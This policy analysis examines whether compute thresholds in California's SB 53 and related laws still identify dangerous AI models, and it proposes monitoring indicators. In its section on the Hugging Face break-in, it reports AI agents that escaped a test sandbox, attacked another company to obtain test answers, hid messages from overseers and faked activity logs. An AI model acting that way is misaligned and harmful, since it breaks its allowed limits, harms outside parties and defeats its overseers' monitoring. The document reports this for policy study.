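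A company whose model has passed a test can run a more realistic study, write a harder test, or assume that the model has the ability and protect against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, takes the third approach and treats the model as having reached the company's lower biology threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of weapon. The company still tests whether it can rule out that a model has reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

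Comparisons with earlier models can partly replace a saturated test. Epoch AI quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's hacking ability as "only modestly above" that of Mythos Preview. This comparison is useful to a company that already knows how people have used the earlier model. But several modest increases can add up to a large one, and the comparison does not show what level of ability is dangerous.

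OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had crossed its "critical" threshold for hacking, according to *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026). This was a stronger claim than saying it could not rule out danger. OpenAI based it on the model's ability to find flaws in real software and combine them into attacks without human help, and it offered the most advanced hacking capability only to selected partners. Such positive evidence is easier to get in hacking than in biology, where nobody can safely let a model's user complete a dangerous task.

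### Writing harder tests

Researchers can also replace an exhausted test with a harder one. The UK government has done this since 2023, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a series of increasingly difficult hacking tests designed to keep pace with the models. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, requires a model to complete an entire attack scenario, and its results show that a harder test can distinguish between models again. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 16.6 percent, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and Mythos 5 36.7 percent. Cybench could not have distinguished Mythos Preview from Mythos 5, because Mythos Preview had already exhausted it.

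Tests built on realistic tasks also leave more room for scores to rise. On a knowledge-work test covered in The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the leading model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3 percent of tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, started with a best score of 2.5 percent in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Fable 5 in July 2026, due to both the newer model and a better agent setup. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. The score rose about 25 points in four months, and at that pace it would pass 90 percent in another eight.

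Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger, replacing questions regularly, publishing error margins and setting a rule in advance for when to retire a test. They also found that tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. These measures should keep tests useful for longer, though judging by the dates in the table, hacking tests may gain only months.

Replacing an old benchmark with a new one complicates a legal threshold, because scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable. The common capability scale could convert the old threshold into a score on the new test if enough models were tested on both, but someone would still have to establish how that score relates to harm. Nobody has shown, for instance, what a model that scores 37 percent on CyScenarioBench could do to a real company.

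Updating benchmarks works much better for hacking than for biology. A computer can grade a hacking test in hours, and researchers can make the next version more like a real attack by adding defenders or more machines. Harder virology questions would again show differences between the leading models, but finding out whether those models help a beginner in the laboratory would take another trial, probably with several hundred people.

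## Has the 10^26 threshold already gone stale?

The threshold of 10^26 operations has probably gone stale as a way to identify frontier models, because at least one leading developer now advances the frontier with models that fall below it. The threshold probably misses dangerous models too, but that is harder to establish, since developers rarely publish a model's training compute alongside evidence of the harm it could do. The best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, is poor evidence either way, because the reasons California's reporting rule did not cover it apparently had nothing to do with compute.

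### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of them had advanced the frontier. That most fell below 10^26 is weak evidence that the threshold has gone stale, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones and nobody expected the small ones to reach it. But by his account, California's threshold also missed some models that advanced the frontier in its first year in force.

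McCandlish did not name the models, give their totals or explain how Anthropic counted. The counting method could change the result for models just under the threshold, because the legal total includes training done after pre-training. If McCandlish's figures left that out, a model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would reach 10^26 once later training made up 30 percent of the total. That share is plausible for a developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning. A model with 3 × 10^25 would reach the threshold only if later training made up 70 percent.

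Shared pre-training raises a similar problem. If Anthropic built several Claude models from one large run, the legal total for each model includes the whole run, even if the company divides it among them in its own accounting. By contrast, a Claude model distilled from a much larger one could fall below the threshold even if its total includes every legally relevant operation.

If outside estimates are right, at least one other developer besides Anthropic has a leading model below 10^26. The table compares McCandlish's disclosure with other published figures. The figures for individual models are Epoch AI's estimates.

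| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Above 10^26 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Most Claude models of 2026, according to McCandlish | 2026 | Below 10^26 |
| Leading models, according to David Sacks | Late 2026 | About 10^27 |

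If the speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is roughly right, the 10^26 threshold was already too high to cover one of the world's most capable models when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025.

Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave the figure of 10^27 while objecting to a proposed threshold of 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His figure seems to conflict with McCandlish's disclosure, but both could be true if some developers use ten times as much compute as Anthropic for models of similar ability. Training compute would then be a poor guide to which models lead. Neither man is neutral, since a high figure for the leading models makes a threshold of 10^25 look too low, and Anthropic, which was asking for federal legislation, has a reason to publicise the weakness of 10^26.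 However, McCandlish has access to Anthropic's own records, while Sacks's figure is given without a list of the models it is based on.

Even at the slower estimated rates of technical progress, we would expect the threshold to miss some capable models by now. The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen threefold a year, a developer can now match what 10^26 operations would have achieved then with about 3 × 10^24. If it has fallen tenfold a year, less than 10^23 is enough. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois adopted the number two or more years later without adjusting it for either rate.

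### Whether the missed models are dangerous

A model can advance the frontier without being able to contribute to severe harm, so McCandlish's disclosure does not by itself show that the threshold misses dangerous models. But a general model that advanced the frontier in 2026 was almost certainly more capable than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra safeguards because of its results on biology tests. Unless Anthropic had removed the newer model's knowledge of biology, it would have had at least as much reason to worry about that model. So there are probably some models below 10^26 that their own developer would treat as potentially dangerous.

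This inference has two weak points. "Advanced the frontier" might refer to one skill, such as programming, or to performance at a given price. And a developer that takes precautions because it cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists.

Hacking would be a better test of the threshold, because the evidence of dangerous capability is much stronger there. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but McCandlish's disclosure leaves open whether the model was above or below 10^26. If it was below, it would be hard to deny that the threshold misses dangerous models. If it was one of the exceptions above the line, the threshold may have worked in the case that mattered most that year.

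### Missed models and missed developers

A company with one model below the threshold can still come under the law because of another. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the act regulates developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. One large enough run therefore appears to be enough, even if the company's later models are smaller. McCandlish's word "most" suggests that at least one Claude model of 2026 was above 10^26. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer.

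Anthropic's duties for its smaller models depend on how each provision is worded. Whistleblower protection covers employees of frontier developers, but the duty to report incidents is narrower. In the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days if it pertains to "one or more of its frontier models". That clause would not require Anthropic to tell the state if a Claude model below 10^26 caused deaths or injuries, though it would if the model were above the threshold. The bill text published by the law firm Sidley likewise ties assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to a developer's frontier models.

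Legislators created this gap on purpose. They narrowed SB 53 to address its opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis from September 2025. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a provision letting the attorney general make adjustments by regulation. Some of today's gaps in coverage would therefore exist even if training methods had not improved since the act passed.

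Newsom had warned of such misses a year earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The act he later signed kept a compute threshold but imposed lighter duties than SB 1047 would have.

A missed developer is a company that has never trained a model above the threshold, so the act imposes no duties on it. DeepSeek was an early example. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack, or to prompt into ignoring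 their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's estimate would also put Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 below the threshold.

This makes the threshold less stale for leading companies than a count of their models would suggest. A leader that trains one very large model has to publish its safety framework and protect its whistleblowers, and outsiders can hold it to its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. The group took for granted that the law applies to OpenAI. Nobody could bring a similar complaint against a company whose models all stay below 10^26.

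The Carnegie Endowment points out that most of the act's requirements also depend on revenue. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore bring in more models from large companies, but a small company that had caught up with them would face only the lighter duties.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters off. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data, looking for the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one stronger, unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

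At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The official was referring to the definition of a critical safety incident, not the 10^26 threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and neither of them mentioned training compute.

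Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the definition, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers deception by a frontier model, but only if the incident meets three conditions.

| Condition | How it applies to the break-in |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Uncertain in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing |
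| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and did not expect an attack on a real company |
| The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited |

KQED reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as applying only to tests meant to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself.

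The case for deception later became stronger. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes the first condition much easier to meet, but the state's official had already commented, and the condition about catastrophic risk would still be an obstacle.

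Arnold and Llerena treat both models they discuss as frontier models, and they do not identify compute as an obstacle anywhere in their legal analysis. OpenAI proposed changes to the law, but not to the number of operations in its threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the act to apply to frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

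At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan may have mixed the two issues by saying that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's "thresholds" when the bill passed. Mission Local takes "thresholds" to mean the level of threat that requires an incident report. If she meant training compute, her remark conflicts with the outside estimates from October 2025, which already put models from two companies above 10^26.

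The break-in therefore illustrates a narrow definition of harm and doesn't prove that 10^26 has failed. But even if legislators widened the definition, the compute threshold could still block a report. OpenAI's proposal would apply only to frontier models, so the developer of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would have no duty to report a similar attack on another company. The state can investigate such a case by other means, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it doing so here. But such an investigation starts only after somebody has found out about the incident.

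### California's proposals from November

On 18 November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency that responds to the year's incidents. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), sets out the report's main recommendations. The state would write baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and be able to shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

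The announcement recommends obligations for developers but no new compute threshold for deciding which developers must meet them. Its baseline standards could still make the threshold less important, because the announcement describes them as binding on all AI companies. Taken literally, that would include DeepSeek and any other company whose models stay below 10^26 operations. Legislators would still have to decide whether a five-person start-up needs the same independent testing as OpenAI, and if they exempted small companies or weak models, they would need some way to identify them.

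Who should be covered was still undecided that month. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a dozen policy researchers on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this among the choices California has to make early on. It also says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials can examine the compute threshold directly during the annual review of the act's definitions.

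### Whether 10^26 captures harmless models

When SB 53 passed, some observers expected the opposite problem. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warned of scope creep, since better hardware and continued investment would push more models over the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation makes a similar argument, citing a projection by Epoch AI. Grok 3 was the first model above 10^26, and Epoch AI expected roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the total nearly doubling each year between those dates.

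If the threshold is meant to single out a handful of exceptional models, 200 is far too many. But the number of companies affected would grow more slowly. Going from 30 models to 200 means about 57 new ones a year, which ten developers could produce by releasing six each. Many of those developers would probably already have duties under the act because of earlier models.

The projection also depends on how developers use better methods. If more of them build their best models with less than 10^26 operations, as McCandlish described, fewer models will cross the threshold than the growth in training runs suggests. Over-capture would then be less of a problem, but the threshold would miss more of the capable models.

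The projected total also doesn't show how many of the 200 models would be harmless. If training methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^26 operations in early 2030 would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^28 when Grok 3 came out. A competently trained general model would then be far more capable than anything available in 2025. Harmless models above the threshold are more likely to be narrow ones, such as a video generator trained on an enormous amount of footage. Whether the state laws would cover such a model depends on how broadly officials read the requirement that a foundation model have many possible uses.

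The threshold can also over-capture older models that were trained wastefully, and Grok 3 may be one. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released seven months later, scored well above it in Scher's data with less than 4 percent of the compute needed to cross the threshold. Newsom signed SB 53 that same month, and the law's definition of a frontier model included Grok 3 but not the stronger DeepSeek model, which anyone could download.

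## What monitoring would show that a threshold has gone stale?

A comparison like the one between Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can show that a threshold misclassifies some models, but not how often. To find that out, someone has to record training compute and dangerous capability for many models, including those the law does not cover. No government is known to do this systematically.

Governments have duties to review their thresholds. The European Commission says its AI Office will continuously monitor technology and industry, and that the Commission may update the European threshold by delegated act, which needs no new law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

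Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for such reviews in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on the number of models above it, recent gains in capability and evidence of more efficient training. Counting the models matters because forecasts are poor. Their own projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 operations, for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. These measures suit a frontier threshold, which they recommend, but would not show directly whether a model below the threshold is dangerous.

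The seven indicators in the table would help fill that gap. Some of the data exist, but no regulator has adopted the proposed combination of indicators and warning levels.

| Indicator | Warning level | What exists already |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest training compute of any model with the dangerous capability | So close to the threshold that it will fall below before the law can change | Epoch AI's compute estimates, paired mostly with tests of general ability |
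| Share of dangerous models below the threshold | Above 10 percent | Separate tests of individual models |
| Months until an open-weight model has the capability | Fewer than it takes to change the threshold | Estimates for hacking from AISI and Epoch AI |
| Rank correlation between compute and capability among the past year's models | Below 0.5 | Public data for some models |
| Ability gained from extra inference | A model below the threshold gains the capability with up to 100 times the usual tokens | AISI's tests at several token budgets |
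| Clustering just below the threshold | At least 10 of the 12 models nearest the threshold are below it | Developers' private compute records |
| Incidents involving models out of scope | One serious incident | State incident reports, which cover only models in scope |

All seven depend on a reference capability that stays the same from year to year. For hacking, this could be completing AISI's 32-step attack simulation, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The monitoring team would have to keep the task, the tools, the token budget and the number of attempts the same. It would also need a separate reference capability for biology, since a model can be dangerous in one field and harmless in the other.

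### The lowest compute that produces the capability

Let C_min be the lowest training compute of any model known to have the reference capability, T the threshold and r the catch-up rate. While C_min is above T, the formula for how long a safety margin lasts also gives the time left before the first miss:

months left = 12 × log(C_min / T) / log(r)

If the most efficient dangerous model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the threshold is 10^26, developers could train an equally capable model below the threshold in about 8 months if the compute required falls by a factor of 10 each year, or in about 18 months if it falls by a factor of 3.

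The warning has to come early enough for legislators to respond. In California, a recommendation made in January could become law that autumn and take effect the following January, so even a quick change takes about a year. At a catch-up rate of 10, C_min falls tenfold in that time, so the warning should come when C_min reaches 10^27, ten times the threshold. At a rate of 3, the warning can come later, at 3 × 10^26.

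Errors in the compute figures pull this indicator down, just as they distorted Scher's catch-up rates. If 20 dangerous models each took 2 × 10^26 operations, and outside estimates were typically off by a factor of two in either direction, the lowest estimate would be around 5.5 × 10^25, and the team would report a miss that had not happened. Using the second-lowest estimate would hardly help, because it would be around 7.5 × 10^25. It is better to obtain the developer's own records for the model with the lowest estimate.

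The team also has to keep re-estimating r, which can change suddenly. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, measured on the same set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a sharp break in the series in February 2026. The logarithmic measure they used had been falling by about 0.022 a year before the break and fell by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Outsiders found the break within weeks of the figures being published.

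The loss figures alone cannot show whether bigger training runs or better methods caused the acceleration, and only better methods change r. To separate the two, the team would need either training compute figures for the same models or experiments that remove one improvement at a time. Erben and colleagues point out that such experiments are prohibitively expensive at the scale of leading models, and ask whether the enforcement authority could set aside money for a few well-chosen ones.

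### A worked register

Imagine a register of 50 models, each tested for the reference capability. Ten are above the compute threshold and 40 are below it.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Below the threshold | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

The threshold misses 4 of the 12 dangerous models, or 33 percent, well over the warning level of 10 percent. A single miss, which could be a testing error, would stay below that level, but two would exceed it.

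Of the ten models above the threshold, two are harmless, so over-capture is 20 percent. Erben and colleagues suggest raising a threshold when evaluations keep finding minimal risk in the models above it. A first filter can tolerate a good deal of over-capture, so a warning level of 50 percent seems reasonable.

The share of models on the correct side of the threshold is a misleading summary. Here it is 44 of 50, or 88 percent, but a threshold too high for any model to reach would still place the 38 harmless models, or 76 percent, on the correct side while missing every dangerous one.

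The register also shows that a threshold can go stale while its proxy remains informative. Eighty percent of the models above the threshold are dangerous, compared with 10 percent of those below, so compute is still a strong predictor of danger. A regulator who looked only at this eightfold difference would conclude that the threshold still works, and one who looked only at the four misses might abandon compute altogether.

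The miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 dangerous models. If these are typical of the dangerous models developers will produce in the future, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run miss rate is 10 to 65 percent. The four missed models may also be versions of a single model from one company, so the register should count developers and model families too.

Testing errors can distort the result even when the team tests every model. Suppose the test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. On average, it would flag 7.3 models above the threshold and 5.4 below it, of which 1.8 would be harmless. The measured miss rate would be 43 percent instead of 33 percent. Most of the error comes from the 36 harmless models below the threshold, because even a low false-alarm rate adds up in a large group. The team should therefore retest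 every apparent miss before reporting it.

### What a sample can show

In reality there are far more models below the threshold than anyone can test thoroughly. If a fraction p of them is dangerous, the chance that n randomly chosen models include no dangerous one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with finding none:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

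If 60 tested models are all harmless, the upper limit, p, is 4.9 percent, so as many as 49 of 1,000 models below the threshold could still be dangerous. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the team would have to test 299 models and find none dangerous. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would require testing 2,995 with the same result.

The same problem would arise in the small register if the team tested all ten models above the threshold but only ten randomly chosen models below it. The team would have a 30 percent chance of finding none of the four dangerous models below the threshold. In that case, it would report that the threshold had caught eight out of eight dangerous models.

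Random sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers, so most tests should go to the models most likely to be dangerous despite their low compute. These are models that were trained unusually efficiently, distilled from a stronger model, or given a lot of post-training. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, mainly to catch false reports. The same search would also find efficient models whose developers reported their compute honestly.

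One way to rank the candidates is to use the common capability scale built by Ho and colleagues, on which ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. If a model took 2 × 10^25 operations to train but scores 0.39 units above what is typical for its date and compute, it performs like a typical model trained with 2 × 10^26 and should be near the top of the list. This is a form of effective compute, which is too disputed to write into a law. It is good enough for choosing which models to test, because a wrong estimate would only lead to a wasted test.

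Testing only the most suspicious models cannot show what share of all models below the threshold are dangerous. If four of the 40 models below the threshold are dangerous, and the team finds three of them by testing the ten most suspicious models in the register, the rate in its sample is 30 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent. To estimate the true rate, the team also needs a separate random sample of the other 30 models. Testing ten of those would have only a one-in-three chance of finding the fourth dangerous model.

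### Whether compute still predicts capability

To see whether the proxy itself is weakening, the team can rank the past year's models by training compute and by capability, then calculate how well the two rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Leaving out older models is essential because compute and capability both rise over time. Suppose three models from one year used 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations and scored 110, 112 and 110. Three models from a later year used 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 operations and scored 150, 152 and 150. Within each year, the ordinary correlation between the logarithm of compute and the score is zero. Across all six models it is 0.77, because the later models generally used more compute and scored higher.

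Something similar has happened with pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 as one basis for common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's loss was also about the same as GPT-4o's.

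Erben and colleagues had described a version of this that would make compute thresholds completely ineffective. Developers would keep the same pre-trained models and improve them through later training that used little compute, so capability would rise while total compute hardly changed. In 2025 they saw no sign of it. Kaplan's figures look like a partial case, though equal losses do not prove that the models shared a base or that the later training used little compute.

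The correlation can also fall when more compute still helps as much as before. If every leading developer used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, small differences in skill could change how their models rank. The team should therefore publish the range of compute along with the correlation. With only 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value of anything from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the team should investigate a one-year drop before changing the threshold.

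Each test should run at several token budgets, because inference compute can change which models count as dangerous. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in thezvi's newsletter *AI #172*, recommends this and wants companies to account for inference in their safety policies when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose three of the register's 36 harmless models below the threshold gain the capability when given 100 times the usual tokens. The threshold then misses 7 of 15 dangerous models, or 47 percent. The register should show the results for both budgets, since the larger one matters mainly for attackers who can pay for it. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the test gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

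### Open-weight models and clustering

A regulator can estimate how long it has to respond to a new capability by subtracting a closed model's release date from that of the first open-weight model to match it. Once the open-weight model is released, the capability can't be recalled. The lag is three to seven months and California's legal process takes at least a year, so this indicator is already past its warning level there. Even reviews twice a year could come too late.

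The team should record the open-weight model's compute as well as its date, because the lag alone does not prove that the threshold missed the model. If possible, it should also measure the lag from when the developer first had the closed model, not from when that model was released.

Checking for clusters of models just below the threshold would show whether developers are planning their training around the law. Economists look for the same pattern, called bunching, in incomes just below a tax threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the team would compare the number of models trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations with the number between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. If each model near the threshold were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 10 out of 12 falling below it would be about 2 percent.

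That calculation exaggerates the evidence if smaller training runs are more common regardless of the law. If 60 percent of models in this range would be below the threshold anyway, the chance of seeing 10 or more there rises to 8 percent. The team would need to compare the pattern with the years before the law, or with similar ranges far from any threshold. It would also need exact figures, because an estimate that is off by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side. Clustering shows only that developers may be avoiding the law, not whether their models are dangerous.

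### Incidents the law does not cover

An incident can reveal a dangerous model that nobody thought to test. For each incident, the team should record the model's training compute, the harm, and which part of the law, if any, excluded the model, though this last entry is the most likely to be wrong.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. California's officials had pointed instead to the definition of a reportable incident. The break-in is evidence of a stale threshold only if the compute threshold excluded it. OpenAI could largely settle which explanation is right by publishing the training compute of the models involved.

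California's Governor announced the state's proposals in November and referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but the announcement does not sort them by training compute. A rising number of incidents could also reflect more users or better detection, so the useful figure is the share of serious incidents that involve models below the threshold.

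Even that share will be too low if the law requires reports only about models above the threshold. The team would have to look for other cases in press reports, security researchers' findings and complaints from employees. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced on Public.law, requires the state's attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of whistleblower reports every year from January 2027. These summaries may reveal some problems, though probably not at companies that have never trained a model above 10^26.

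### Who could run it

| Body | What it could contribute | What it may demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compute records and its own tests | Notifications, documents and access to models on the EU market |
| EU scientific panel | Formal alerts about particular models | It can ask the Commission to request information |
| Joint Research Centre | Methods and studies | Nothing from developers |
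| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests of American and foreign models | Access by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking tests repeated over several years | Access by agreement |
| California Department of Technology | Annual recommendations on definitions | Nothing; it invites comments |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and companies' risk summaries | Reports from developers covered by SB 53 |
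| California attorney general | Whistleblower summaries and investigations | Evidence, by subpoena |
| Epoch AI | Compute estimates and capability scores | Nothing |

The AI Office has the strongest powers. As Erben and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use, even for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, and to hand over the documents on request. If the documents don't settle whether a provider has complied, the office can evaluate the model. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the office to a model below the threshold, and the Commission can then designate it as posing systemic risk.

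However, the Act exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. These include some of the models that most need monitoring. The exemption hinders monitoring less than it might seem to, because anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, and developers often publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate its training compute.

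The American and British institutes have the opposite problem. They have experience testing for dangerous capabilities, but they need developers' cooperation to test closed models. A company has reason to offer its most impressive model for testing, but little reason to volunteer one that was cheap to train and that no law covers.

California's Department of Technology has the clearest duty to review a definition but very little private information to use. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says that the department would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, tells people not to include confidential information, and allows the department to publish responses with their authors' names. A company with relevant trade secrets therefore had no safe way to share them through the form. McCandlish's disclosure came six months after the deadline, but the department can still consider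 it because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

Two new California laws could bring in more expertise. According to the Governor, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes SB 53 itself as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

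No body on the list could track all seven indicators alone. The most practical arrangement would be for the AI Office to collect compute figures, the British and American institutes to run the same tests on an agreed list of models, and Epoch AI to publish what outsiders can check. The institutes would need the AI Office's figures, or at least to be told in confidence whether each model is above or below each threshold.

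### Secret compute figures

Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reports that McCandlish accepted a competitive disadvantage in disclosing that most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26. Outsiders still had to guess which ones. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter guessed that the Mythos and Fable models had used more and several Opus models less. The post also says that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which removes one doubt about how Anthropic counted.

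Companies may also time their disclosures to influence the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that regular reviews could encourage this. A monitoring scheme that depends on voluntary figures will therefore tend to receive them when they support someone's position.

A regulator can check reported training compute by asking for two calculations, one from the chips and their running time and the other from the model's size and training data. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they treat a gap of more than ten as evidence of non-compliance. Near a threshold, however, a much smaller gap can matter. A company that used 3 × 10^26 operations could report 9 × 10^25 in one of the calculations, a gap of only 3.3. For models near the threshold, the regulator should ask for an explanation of any gap above two.

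Cloud companies' billing records could provide another check, but they give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and a developer can divide the work among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, where the AI Office can't easily reach them. Energy records can help if developers keep them in enough detail.

Erben and colleagues also describe inferring a model's compute from its test scores, but this method is unsuitable for measuring drift because it assumes a known relation between compute and capability, which is what the monitoring team is trying to measure. If the team used it to fill gaps in the register, it would overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model and place the model above the threshold, and the data would not show that the threshold had missed it. An unexpectedly good score is still a reason to ask for the model's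 compute records.

Scher and Thiergart describe stronger checks, designed for agreements between countries. A data centre would record what its chips had done, and an inspector would rerun part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trusted. The operator would also show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large hidden training run. To test a model, both sides could use a protected processor that runs only code they have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, when most of these methods needed years of development, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state. A regulator checking a company in its own country faces a weaker opponent and can send inspectors.

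Companies could also let outside evaluators confirm each model's training compute without making it public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing among different uses. The company also plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Once training compute is confirmed, a regulator could publish only the number of models in each range, such as 5 × 10^25 to 10^26, which is enough to measure clustering without revealing any one company's figure.

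### When the monitoring tests go stale

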